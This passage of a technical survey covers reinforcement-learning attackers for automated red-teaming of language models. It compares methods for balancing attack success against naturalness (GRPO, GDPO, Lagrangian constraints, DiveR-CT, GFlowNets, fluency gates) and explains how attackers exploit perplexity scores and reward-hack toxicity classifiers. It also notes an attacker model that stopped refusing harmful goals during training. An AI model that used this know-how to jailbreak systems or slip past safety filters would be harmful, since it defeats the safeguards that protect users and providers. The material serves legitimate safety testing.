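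The same gap affects how we read published results. Hardy and colleagues report how often ASTPrompter drew unsafe replies and the mean log perplexity of its attacks. We can't tell from those two figures how many of the successful attacks would pass a given perplexity filter, because we would need the perplexities of the successful attacks alone.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward for a prompt-injection attacker that is 1 when the target agent completes both the injected task and the user's own task, and 0 otherwise.

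### Rewards on different scales

Two rewards with equal weights can have unequal influence. Training compares each attempt with the average, so a reward matters to the extent that it varies between attempts. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning symbolic music into programs, warns that summing rewards before normalizing them can let high-variance rewards dominate, regardless of what the designer intended.

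The same weights can produce very different attackers, depending on how much each reward varies. Suppose 5% of attacks succeed. A success reward of 0 or 1 then has a variance of $0.05 \times 0.95$, or about 0.05. If naturalness is the average log-probability per token, it might have a standard deviation of 0.7 (a variance of 0.49). With equal weights and no correlation between the rewards, naturalness accounts for about 91% of the variance of the sum. If the designer instead measures naturalness with a gibberish classifier whose output has a standard deviation of 0.02, it accounts for less than 1%.

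The balance also shifts during training. When the success rate reaches 50%, the variance of the success reward is 0.25, and the log-probability score's share of the total variance falls from 91% to 66%. Once every attack is readable, a readability score hardly varies, so it stops affecting training. This fits Hong and colleagues' report that their gibberish penalty soon had little further effect.

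Designers often adjust the scale of rewards by hand. Tan and colleagues pass their similarity measures through $e^{kx}-1$ and set $k = \ln(11/6)$ to match the size of their other rewards, so an input of 1 gives a penalty of 5/6. *MO-GRPO* (2025) automates the adjustment by reweighting each reward according to its variance, so that all contribute evenly. It reports that without this adjustment, training can improve one objective while making the others worse. Its experiments cover simple choice problems, machine translation and instruction following.

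### Group normalization in GRPO and GDPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used training algorithm that normalizes rewards in a way that can hide the difference between objectives. The attacker makes several attempts at the same task. GRPO then gives each attempt an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

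With several objectives, the usual practice is to add up the rewards and then apply this formula to the totals. Dividing by the standard deviation puts every group on the same scale, however much the totals within it differ.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a group of two attempts and two rewards of 0 or 1. Applied to an attacker, the example compares two groups in which the first attempt earns nothing and the second is natural. The totals are 0 and 1 if the second attempt fails, and 0 and 2 if it succeeds. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both groups, so it reinforces a natural attempt that fails as strongly as one that succeeds.

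Liu and colleagues propose group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), which normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results. The second attempt now gets +0.71 for naturalness alone and +1.41 for naturalness and success together. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of groups, so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

The difference between the methods is larger when the two rewards conflict. Suppose one attempt succeeds but is unnatural, the other is natural but fails, and the designer gives success a weight of 1 and naturalness a weight of $v$. The totals are 1 and $v$. GRPO gives the successful attempt an advantage of +0.71 for any $v$ below 1 and −0.71 for any $v$ above 1. A weight of 0.99 therefore has the same effect as a weight of 0.01, but moving from 0.99 to 1.01 flips the sign. GDPO gives the successful attempt $0.71(1-v)$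 before the batch step, which changes gradually with $v$. At $v=1$, both methods give zero, so separate normalization does not help when two equally weighted rewards are exactly opposed.

A group of four attempts shows the effect of scale. Naturalness here is the average log-probability per token, and both weights are 1.

| Attempt | Success | Naturalness | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage before the batch step |
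|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd wording, succeeds | 1 | −6 | −5 | −1.31 | +0.09 |
| Ordinary wording, fails | 0 | −3 | −3 | +0.78 | +0.21 |
| Slightly odd wording, fails | 0 | −4 | −4 | −0.26 | −0.50 |
| Ordinary wording, fails | 0 | −3 | −3 | +0.78 | +0.21 |

GRPO discourages the only successful attack more than anything else in the group. GDPO mildly encourages that attack and discourages the attempt that is neither natural nor successful. Under GDPO, the two ordinary failures still score slightly higher than the success, because with equal weights naturalness counts as much as success. The designer could also fix the problem in this group by keeping GRPO and cutting the weight on naturalness to a quarter, but that weight might be wrong later in training.

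Separate normalization can also amplify noise. If a classifier gives four attempts naturalness scores of 0.980, 0.980, 0.980 and 0.981, the last one gets an advantage of +1.5 for naturalness. The only successful attack in a group of four gets the same advantage for its success. *Decomposer*'s version of GDPO adds a small constant to the standard deviation before dividing, but this helps only when the spread is close to the constant. GDPO therefore suits a naturalness score whose small differences reflect real differences in naturalness.

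The published evidence for GDPO comes mainly from other tasks. Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model to call software tools in a required format. Over five runs, the model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which should preserve more of the difference between totals. Accuracy was 29.3%, but the model never learned the format.

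They also trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. The smallest model solved 29.8% of problems from the AIME competition before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. Its share of overlong answers fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO. Both methods made overlong answers much rarer, but GRPO reduced accuracy far more. For the larger models, the differences in accuracy were smaller and GRPO was sometimes slightly more accurate. On the MATH benchmark, for example, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 94.1% with GRPO and 93.9% with GDPO.

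He et al. use GDPO to train a prompt-injection attacker, giving the most weight to success, less to using strategies that earlier attacks did not cover, and the least to correct formatting.

### An easy reward and a rare one

A pretrained attacker can score well on naturalness by asking any harmless question, but nearly all of its early attacks against a well-defended target fail.

Suppose 2% of attacks succeed and the attacker makes eight attempts per group. The chance that a group contains no success is $0.98^8$, or about 85%. In those groups the attempts differ only in naturalness, so the attacker can learn only about naturalness from them. Reducing the weight on naturalness doesn't help under GRPO, because if every reward in the group is a tenth as large, the standard deviation is a tenth as large too, and the advantages stay the same.

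A fall in attack success can reinforce itself. If the attacker drifts towards pleasant, harmless questions and its success rate falls to 0.5%, about 96% of groups contain no success. The attacker then has fewer successful examples to learn from, and training may settle on text that is natural but useless as an attack.

Liu and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in their mathematics experiments, where staying under the length limit was much easier than solving the problem. With both GRPO and GDPO, the model earned the full reward for length within about 100 training steps, while its correctness dropped. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. With GRPO, for instance, the share of overlong answers on AIME moved by less than half a percentage point. The model clearly started writing longer answers again only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

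The weights barely mattered under GDPO either, so the way they cancel under GRPO can't fully explain this result. Liu and colleagues attribute the weights' small effect to the difference in difficulty between the two rewards, and found that the weights behaved more predictably once they gave the length reward only for correct answers. Their 7-billion-parameter model already solved 55% of the AIME problems before this training. An attacker that starts with a 2% success rate has far fewer successes to learn from, so the easy reward might dominate the rare one even more.

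Which reward is easy to earn depends on the target. Against a weakly defended target, the attacker may find a crude attack that works almost every time before the naturalness term has had much effect. All the attempts in a group then succeed, so the success reward no longer distinguishes between them.

### Jumps between extremes

A designer who wants a compromise will usually try different weights until the attacker looks right. This search fails with the strong, balanced and mild attackers because no weight makes the balanced one best. The mild attacker is best at $w=0.49$ and the strong one at $w=0.51$, so success jumps from 10% to 90%.

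Jumps can appear even when the front has no dent. Das and Dennis note that evenly spaced weights often give very unevenly spaced points, because each weight selects the point where the front has a particular slope. If the front is nearly straight, its slope hardly changes, so a small change in weight moves the best point a long way.

For example, suppose the front is the curve $N = 1 - S^{1.2}$, which bulges outwards only slightly. Setting the derivative of $J_w$ to zero gives

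$$S = \left(\frac{w}{1.2\,(1-w)}\right)^5$$

up to a maximum of 1. If the designer trains nine attackers with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, four of them have success below 0.06, one has 0.40 and four have 1.00. Every attacker with success between 0.25 and 0.75 needs a weight between 0.476 and 0.531. A designer could easily look at the nine results and conclude that no compromise exists, although the front is full of them.

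Language-model attackers can be similarly sensitive, as Perez and colleagues' results for different weights on the KL penalty show.

Hayes and colleagues call tuning the weights by repeated trial "a semi-blind manual process". The designer stops at the first acceptable result and never learns how much better another weight might have been. They describe two studies of a controller for a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly and smoothly. The first combined both aims into one reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining them and found better controllers. They also point out that doubling the weight on an objective doesn't generally double how much of it you get, so the weights are a poor guide to outcomes.

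### When a weighted sum is good enough

A strong objection to the convex-hull argument is that the dents disappear when policies can be random. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states that the average returns available to random policies form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) places the Pareto front on the boundary of that polytope.

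Roijers and colleagues explain why with an example. Three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). No weighted sum is highest for the third action, but choosing between the first two at random gives an average of (1.5, 1.5), better than (1, 1) on both objectives. Some mixture likewise improves on any point in a dent in the front. Mixing the best policies for weighted sums is enough to cover the whole front.

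This result applies to a language-model attacker because it samples its output at random, and by this standard the balanced attacker isn't on the front. But the result concerns average returns. The mixture of the strong and mild attackers beats the balanced attacker on both averages, but it is much worse at getting individual attacks past a filter, as the filter example shows. Training on a weighted sum also won't usually produce the mixture. Except at the weight where the strong and mild attackers tie, one of them has the higher weighted sum, so a designer who wants the mixture has to train both and then mix them.

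The KL penalty in many attackers' rewards softens this. Suppose the strong, balanced and mild attackers are three styles available to one attacker, whose starting model uses each a third of the time. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy uses each style in proportion to $e^{J_w/\beta}$. For $\beta = 0.1$ and $w = 0.5$, it uses the strong and mild styles 38% of the time each and the balanced style 23% of the time. At $w = 0.55$, the strong style rises to 54%, a gradual change instead of a jump. For $\beta = 0.01$, the same change in $w$ takes the strong style to more than 99.9%. Even with the larger penalty, the balanced style stays below its starting share of a third for any $w$, so training still moves the attacker away from it.

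A weighted sum is exactly right when both quantities add up across attacks and the designer knows how much of one is worth a given amount of the other. Suppose people review every attack and unnatural ones take longer to read. The total reading time depends only on the average time per attack, and the designer can set the weight from the value of a success and the cost of an hour's work. Roijers and colleagues make the same point about minerals with known market prices, where the weighted sum is the total revenue.

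A weighted sum can also be good enough when the designer needs a single attacker and can check the result directly. ASTPrompter, for example, used one and is useful for finding failures, whether or not a better attacker was available. The two rewards should vary by similar amounts, and early attempts should succeed often enough that most groups of attempts include a success.

Mapping the whole trade-off is harder. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compares methods on problems with discrete states and actions, and reports that scalarization functions often fail to approximate the Pareto front accurately. When trained attackers cluster at the two ends of a plot of the two rewards, the designer can try more weights between those on either side of the gap. If new points fill the gap, the front was only nearly straight. If the gap remains, the cause may be a dent in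 the front or a training failure. A hand-written attack method that lands in the gap would show that attackers with that trade-off exist and the weighted sum is missing them.

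## Constraints, gates and other replacements for the weighted sum

A designer who knows how natural the attacks must be can state that as a requirement, instead of searching for a weight that happens to produce it. Training then maximizes one objective while keeping another above a threshold:

$$\max\; S \quad \text{subject to} \quad N \ge c$$

As before, $S$ is the attacker's average success and $N$ is its average naturalness. The lowest acceptable naturalness is $c$. *Auto-RT* (2025) describes it as common practice in automated red teaming to use constraint terms, including ones that keep attacks close to natural language.

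### A constraint and its multiplier

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so designers usually turn the constraint into a naturalness term whose weight changes during training. The attacker maximizes

$$S + \lambda\,(N - c)$$

where the weight $\lambda$ is called a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the designer's program measures $N$ and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda - \eta\,(N - c)\big)$$

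The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier changes. Suppose the threshold is 0.7, the step size is 2 and the multiplier starts at 1.

| Update | Multiplier in use | Measured naturalness | Change | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.4 |

The attacker breaks the constraint in the first two rounds, so the multiplier rises and naturalness counts for more relative to success. In the third round naturalness exceeds 0.7, so the multiplier falls. If naturalness stayed above 0.7, the multiplier would eventually reach zero, and the attacker would be trained on success alone until naturalness fell below 0.7 again.

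The multiplier can overshoot in both directions. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for red-teaming methods, maximizes toxicity and novelty under a limit on gibberish, and reports that a badly chosen step size causes severe oscillation in the multiplier and unstable training. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a widely recognized problem even with a single multiplier. Its remedy includes an extra penalty that grows with the square of the violation. According to *ReLOAD* (2023), thresholds near either end of the scale seldom cause oscillation, because one reward dominates and the problem is close to an ordinary single-reward one. Oscillation mostly affects intermediate thresholds, which a designer looking for a compromise would choose.

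A better step size doesn't always help, because the attacker is still maximizing a weighted sum at any moment and so can't settle on a point inside a dent in the front. Suppose the strong, balanced and mild attackers from the previous section, with success and naturalness of (0.90, 0.10), (0.45, 0.45) and (0.10, 0.90), must have naturalness of at least 0.4. The balanced attacker meets the requirement and succeeds far more often than the mild one. But the strong attacker has the highest reward whenever $\lambda$ is below 1, and the mild attacker whenever it is above 1. If training finds the attacker with the highest reward each time, the multiplier rises past 1 while the strong attacker is selected and falls back below 1 while the mild one is, and the balanced attacker is never selected.

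Over a long run, the strong attacker is used five-eighths of the time and the mild attacker three-eighths. Average success is 60% and average naturalness is exactly 0.4, so the run as a whole satisfies the constraint. But a filter that blocks every attack with naturalness below 0.4 would stop everything from the strong attacker, and only 3.75% of all attacks would pass it and succeed, compared with 45% for the balanced attacker.

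Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this result. Under standard assumptions, the actions taken while the multiplier keeps updating satisfy the constraints in the long run and earn close to the best possible reward. But the policy may not be a good one at the point when training stops. Their example is an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a third. A policy that moves at random does this perfectly, but no fixed weights on the three rewards will produce such a policy. They propose giving the policy the current multiplier as an input and continuing to update the multiplier while the policy is in use. In red teaming, the attacks collected over a whole run may therefore meet an average requirement even if the final attacker doesn't.

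### DiveR-CT

Zhao and colleagues built DiveR-CT on the curiosity-driven method of Hong and colleagues, which adds up rewards for toxicity, readability and novelty. DiveR-CT turns the toxicity and readability rewards into constraints. The average probability that a reply is unsafe must reach a chosen level, and the attacks must stay below a limit on gibberish. The attacker then maximizes the rest of the objective, which mainly rewards novel wording and meaning and keeps the KL penalty and entropy bonus at their old weights.

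An attacker trained to maximize toxicity is rewarded for raising a reply's score from 0.83 to 0.96, even if it has to repeat a familiar attack to do so. Zhao and colleagues argue that this difference hardly matters to a tester, especially as the toxicity classifier is imperfect. DiveR-CT instead uses a constraint that requires the average score to reach a threshold. Once it does, the attacker gains nothing from more toxicity and is free to look for different attacks.

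Both multipliers start at 1, and the settings list a maximum of 10. The program divides all the weights by their total, so if the safety multiplier is at 10 and the gibberish multiplier at 1, the novelty and KL terms together get only a twelfth of the weight. In one run plotted in the paper, the safety multiplier quickly rose to its maximum and stayed there for about the first 200 steps. Early training was therefore mostly a search for attacks that work, and variety came later.

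After that, the safety score and its multiplier rose and fell in waves. Zhao and colleagues consider this useful because they want a collection of attacks, not a finished attacker. They suggest that each wave acts as a small reset, after which the attacker succeeds again on new topics. The gibberish multiplier moved less. They also tried step sizes of 0.005, 0.1 and 0.2 and found little difference, whereas *RedRFT* reports sensitivity to step size.

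The main experiment used a small GPT-2 model as both attacker and target. Comparing the diversity of two methods is fair only if they succeed equally often, so Zhao and colleagues adjusted the toxicity weight in Hong and colleagues' method to match DiveR-CT's success rates. The success rate is the share of generated prompts whose replies get an unsafe probability above 0.5. Both diversity columns cover only successful attacks, and higher values mean more variety.

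| Method | Attack success rate | Diversity of wording | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity reward and KL penalty only | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.031 |
| Curiosity-driven, weight 1.0 | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.378 |
| Curiosity-driven, weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.391 |
| Curiosity-driven, weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.829 | 0.355 |
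| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.843 | 0.402 |

DiveR-CT does better in every pair, but only the difference in wording at the highest success rate is large compared with the variation between the three runs of each method. Its success rates are also close to the thresholds set for them, with thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 giving 48.5%, 68.6% and 86.9%. The weights in the curiosity-driven method don't correspond to success rates as directly. When Zhao and colleagues gave that method their improved novelty reward and left the toxicity weight at 0.4, its success rate fell from 69% to 48%.

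The same test suggests that constraints are not the main source of the extra diversity. With the new novelty reward, the curiosity-driven method's diversity of meaning rose from 0.355 to 0.387, about two-thirds of the way to DiveR-CT's 0.402, and its success rate rose from 44% to 48%.

The evidence for constraining naturalness in particular is weaker still. A version of DiveR-CT that kept readability as a reward had almost the same success rate as the full method. It scored 0.811 for wording and 0.385 for meaning, while the full method scored 0.834 and 0.391, but these differences are within the variation between runs. In either design, a readability classifier soon stops distinguishing between attacks, so the result may be weak evidence about constraints on a more demanding naturalness score.

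Zhao and colleagues also compared the attacks with prompts from a manually curated safety dataset by measuring shared word sequences. At the middle success rate, DiveR-CT scored 0.070 and the curiosity-driven method 0.040. Untrained sampling scored 0.170, but almost none of its prompts succeeded. By this measure, training removed most of the resemblance to the dataset, though DiveR-CT lost less of it than the curiosity-driven method.

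Zhao and colleagues also tested for over-optimization, a form of reward hacking in which the attacker exploits quirks of the classifier that scores it. They rescored the collected attacks with a second classifier that was not used in training. The success rate of the attacker trained only for toxicity was much lower under this classifier, while DiveR-CT kept a higher success rate than the curiosity-driven method at all three levels. This is consistent with the idea that an attacker exploits the classifier less when it isn't rewarded for pushing scores towards the maximum. However, the paper is inconsistent about the second classifier, which is a Danish hate-speech classifier in the main text and an English one in the appendix. If it was the Danish one, it was poorly suited to English prompts.

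### Multiplied scores

A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a very low score on another. Multiplying the scores largely prevents this. Bullwinkel and colleagues score each prompt as $f(c+h)/200$, where $f$ is the grade for faithfulness to the goal, $c$ for strategy compliance and $h$ for coherence. Without the multiplication by $f$, the attacker could get a good score by drifting to an easier topic and writing about it fluently.

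Suppose one prompt pursues the goal in clumsy language, and another is polished but has almost nothing to do with the goal.

| Prompt | $f$ | $c$ | $h$ | Average grade, as a fraction of 10 | Product score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy but faithful | 8 | 6 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Polished but off target | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

The average gives the polished prompt a slightly higher score, while the product scores the faithful prompt more than four times as high as the polished one. Coherence affects the product less strongly than faithfulness does, because the formula adds coherence to strategy compliance before multiplying.

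The product also applies only within the prompt score. Bullwinkel and colleagues follow Liu and colleagues in normalizing the prompt score and the reward for success separately, then add them with weights of 0.5 and 1, so an attacker can still earn some reward for a well-written prompt that fails. When they trained an attacker and a defender together using a plain weighted sum instead of separate normalization, the defender became more vulnerable on average. The success rate of one set of jailbreaks against it rose from 22% to 30%, but results varied so much across three runs that the size of the effect is uncertain.

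A designer could instead multiply success by naturalness. If each attack scores 0 or 1 on both, only an attack that is both successful and natural gets a nonzero score. An attacker that alternates between successful gibberish and harmless small talk then gets nothing, whereas a weighted sum would give it half the maximum score on average.

The product of strength and naturalness can also select some attackers in a dent in the trade-off curve. If every attack has its attacker's average naturalness, the strong and mild attackers each score $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, and the balanced attacker scores $0.45 \times 0.45 = 0.20$. An attacker with 0.25 on both scales would score only 0.06, so the product would not select it.

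A product may give the attacker nothing to learn from early in training. If faithfulness is zero for every attempt in a group, every prompt score is zero, even if some attempts are much more coherent than others. Bullwinkel and colleagues' training algorithm ignores a reward that is identical across a group. Small differences are less of a problem because separate normalization enlarges them.

Multiplying success by naturalness would often produce groups of attempts from which the attacker learns nothing. Suppose 2% of early attacks succeed and half of those are natural. With eight attempts per group, about 92% of groups would contain no attack that is both successful and natural. Under a weighted sum, the attacker would still learn about naturalness from those groups, although this might lead it to write harmless text.

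Bullwinkel and colleagues observed a temporary version of this problem. One of their attackers writes out its reasoning before it produces a prompt, and the reasoning and the prompt are scored separately. The reasoning score includes commitment to the task as a multiplier, because the underlying model often recognized the task as harmful and refused it in its reasoning. The reasoning score stayed near zero for about ten training steps and then rose quickly. The attacker's success rate on a standard set of harmful goals went from 0% before training to 79%. Feedback from the prompt score may have helped the attacker through the early steps.

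### Sampling in proportion to reward

Most reinforcement learning looks for the attacks with the highest reward. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is instead trained to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward. If there were only three possible attacks, with rewards of 6, 3 and 1, a reward-maximizing attacker would always write the first, while a GFlowNet would write them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

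Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, train an attacker in this way. Its reward for an attack $x$ is a product:

$$R(x) = T(x)^{1/\beta} \times p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

$T(x)$ is the geometric mean of a classifier's toxicity probabilities for several replies, and $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the likelihood of the whole attack under the reference model. Two temperatures in the exponents, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, set how strongly each factor counts. If two attacks are equally likely under the reference model but have toxicities of 0.9 and 0.45, the attacker should write the first twice as often as the second when $\beta = 1$. When $\beta = 0.1$, it should write the first $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as often.

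Training minimizes the squared error

$$\big(\ln Z + \ln \pi(x) - \ln R(x)\big)^2$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the attacker's probability of writing $x$, and $Z$ is an estimate of the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks. The error is zero for every attack when $\pi(x) = R(x)/Z$. The attacker learns from stored attacks as well as new ones, so a rare success can contribute to training many times.

The two objectives still have to be balanced under this method, because the logarithm of the reward is a weighted sum, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln T(x) + \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln p_{\text{ref}}(x)$. Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with three grammatical prompts that all have nearly the maximum toxicity score. The logarithms of their likelihood factors are −83, −88 and −26, so the attacker should write the third, which is much shorter, more than $10^{24}$ times as often as either of the others. Raising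 $\gamma$ tenfold would reduce the third prompt's advantage over the first to a factor of about 300. But if the likelihood factor has too little weight, the attacker may produce unnatural text that fools the toxicity classifier.

### A second training stage

Lee and colleagues found that small changes in $\beta$ moved their attacker between toxic attacks with little variety and varied attacks that rarely worked. Targets with safety training made this worse, because they gave toxic replies to so few prompts. They therefore added a second stage:

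1. They store the prompts that the GFlowNet attacker writes during training.
2. They keep those that exceed one threshold for toxicity and another for likelihood.
3. They return to the original pretrained model and train it to imitate the prompts they kept, giving each equal weight.

A prompt that barely passes both thresholds now counts as much as one with a far higher reward. Unlike DiveR-CT's constraints on averages, the thresholds apply to each prompt, so fluency in one prompt can't offset gibberish in another.

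Against Gemma-2b-it, a small safety-trained model, 11.6% of the first-stage attacker's prompts drew replies that the classifier rated toxic, compared with 85.2% after the second stage. An attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning reached 98.5%, but it wrote almost the same prompt every time, and that prompt failed completely against nine of the ten other models tested. The two-stage attacker succeeded with 23% to 77% of its prompts on those ten models.

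In a run against Llama-2-7b-chat, the first stage took nearly 42 hours and the imitation stage took about two. The imitation stage works only if the first stage finds enough good prompts. In that experiment, the GFlowNet attacker collected 9,021 prompts that passed both thresholds, while a curiosity-driven attacker collected none.

### Stable-GFlowNet and gibberish

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, traced some of the instability to $Z$, which is hard to estimate because there are so many possible attacks. Their method compares two attacks at a time, so $Z$ cancels:

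$$\left(\ln\frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)} - \ln\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right)^2$$

If one attack has twice the reward of another, the attacker should write it twice as often, whatever the total reward of all attacks. The method also skips pairs whose rewards are close, because the difference may come from chance variation in the target's replies or the classifier's scores.

The other change is a fluency gate. Toxicity classifiers may give gibberish a score of 0.2 or 0.3, which is enough to steer an attacker toward gibberish if it has found nothing better. Multiplying the reward by the attack's likelihood under the reference model prevents this, but also ties the attacker to what that model tends to write. Kwon and colleagues instead leave the reward unchanged if the attack is fluent enough and remove it otherwise.

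Their gate averages the log-probabilities of the seven least likely tokens in the attack and compares the result with a threshold, for which about −10 worked well. An ordinary sentence with one unusual surname can pass, because the other six tokens raise the average. Adding small talk doesn't help a garbled phrase pass, because the garbled tokens are still the least likely ones. A threshold on the total log-probability would penalize longer messages. With the limit of −150 that they give as an example, it would reject an ordinary 60-token message with an average log-probability of −3 per token.

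The table shows how many successful attacks each design found among 1,024 prompts, counting attacks with similar meanings as one. The target was a small Qwen model.

| Treatment of fluency | Original GFlowNet loss | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply by reference likelihood | 14 | 20 |
| Threshold on total log-probability | 65 | 78 |
| Threshold on the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

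With the original loss, replacing the likelihood factor with the gate raised the count from 14 to 67. Switching to the pairwise loss raised it to 108, and skipping close pairs raised it to 121. Most of the relative gain therefore came from the change in how fluency was treated. Comparing each attack with the average or median of its batch also removes $Z$, and gave counts of 106 and 110. The advantage of the pairwise loss is that it lets the program skip close pairs.

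In the main comparison, over three runs, the full method averaged 134 distinct attacks with a 93% success rate, and the earlier GFlowNet method averaged 18 with a 94% success rate. The earlier method was run without Lee and colleagues' second stage, which also uses thresholds and might have narrowed the gap. These counts measure variety among successful attacks, but they don't show how closely the attacks resemble users' messages, because the gate only sets a minimum for fluency.

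### What a tester can set and reach

These methods differ in what the tester chooses and in whether they can find attackers, such as the balanced one, that lie in a non-convex part of the Pareto front.

| Method | What the tester sets | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | How much naturalness is worth in units of success | Only points on the convex hull |
| Constraint with a multiplier | The minimum average for the constrained objective | Points on the convex hull, and mixtures of them over a run |
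| Product | How strongly each score counts | Some points in a dent, including the balanced attacker |
| GFlowNet | A temperature for each factor | A spread of attacks, with more where the reward is higher |
| Gate on each attack | The minimum naturalness of every attack that earns a reward | The most successful attacker above the minimum, even in a dent |

With a gate at 0.4, the strong attacker earns nothing, the mild one earns 0.10 and the balanced one earns 0.45, so training should favour the balanced attacker. This makes a gate the closest match to a filter with a known threshold. The gate shares the product's weakness, because an attacker whose early attempts all fall below it gets no reward to learn from. A pretrained attacker usually starts with fluent text, so a fluency gate is less likely to cause this problem than a requirement for success.

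A GFlowNet whose reward is success times naturalness would use the balanced style 53% of the time and the other two 24% each. This suits a tester who wants varied attacks, but the tester can't directly set the success rate or the average naturalness.

A constraint or gate could limit how reliably a detector can distinguish attacks from ordinary inputs, rather than use a fluency score. Jailbreak-Zero relies on preference data and guided decoding instead of combining scores in a reward.

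A tester can trace the trade-off by repeating the training with different naturalness thresholds, such as 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Thresholds let the tester choose which naturalness levels to measure, whereas evenly spaced weights can leave large gaps between the resulting attackers.

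## How attackers exploit the naturalness score

Weights, thresholds and gates all treat the naturalness score as accurate. But the score is only a proxy for how likely the target's users are to send a given text, which designers can't easily measure. A proxy can be right about nearly all text and still fail in training, because training searches for texts that score well rather than picking them at random.

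Suppose a million possible texts pass a naturalness check, and only 1,000 of them are nonsense. Suppose one in 100,000 of the sensible texts works as an attack, compared with one in 100 of the nonsense texts, because the target's safety training covered few nonsense inputs. About ten sensible texts and ten nonsense texts would then earn both the naturalness reward and the attack reward. Nonsense would make up 0.1% of the texts that pass the check, but about half of those that earn both rewards.

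### Likelihood and quality

Perplexity stops being a good measure of quality when it gets very low. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), 146 crowdworkers rated 100 sentences that ranged from unlikely to very likely under a language model. Ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell, and the most likely sentences were surprisingly poor. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) proposes that human-like text has a negative log-probability close to the model's entropy, the average for text the model generates. *Mirostat* (2020) describes a similar pattern in longer texts. Human writing settles at a steady level of predictability, while generated text becomes repetitive if the program picks only from the most likely tokens and incoherent if it picks from too many.

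An attacker rewarded for average log-probability keeps gaining reward as it lowers perplexity, even below the level of human text. Even so, *A Probability--Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers commonly judge a text's quality by its probability.

Perplexity and human judgement can also disagree when nobody is trying to exploit the score. *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022) presents a method for making a model's output less toxic. The output had 109% higher perplexity than an earlier method's, but people rated it at least as fluent.

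### A token search that reached low perplexity

*FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes in detail an optimizer exploiting a perplexity score. The method searches over tokens rather than training a policy. It repeatedly inserts, deletes or swaps a token in the prompt and keeps the candidates with the best combined score, which includes the prompt's effect on the target model and the prompt's average log-probability under that model.

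The search produced one prompt that people would find nonsensical but that had a perplexity of 17.6 under Llama-2-7B. According to Thompson and Sklar, the optimizer reached such scores by finding strange text to which the target model happened to assign high probability, or by repeating a token or short phrase many times.

Repetition lowers perplexity because language models assign a high probability to further repetition. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the probability of a repeated sentence rose almost every time the sentence appeared again. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) finds the same effect in recent models that reason at length before answering. Models learn this pattern from ordinary text. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) counts words in Wikipedia and finds that the more often a word has already appeared in a passage,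 the more likely it is to appear again.

Repeated tokens can therefore hide nonsense, just as predictable small talk can. A text of twenty tokens with probability 1/1,000 each, followed by eighty repeated tokens with probability 0.9 each, has a perplexity of only 4.3.

Thompson and Sklar made two changes to the score. They averaged the log-probabilities from several models, because a text that exploits a quirk of one model is unlikely to exploit the others too. If a string has a perplexity of 20 under one model and 2,000 under two others, the averaged score corresponds to a perplexity of about 430. Averaging can't do much about repetition, though, since all the models expect it. They therefore added a separate penalty,

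$$\frac{C}{M}\sum_v (n_v-1)^{1.5}$$

where $n_v$ is the number of times token $v$ appears in the prompt, $M$ is the prompt's length and $C$ sets the strength. A token that appears twice adds 1 to the sum, and one that appears ten times adds 27. They set $C$ so that a swap that repeats a token for the first time is worthwhile only if it makes the whole prompt about six times as likely.

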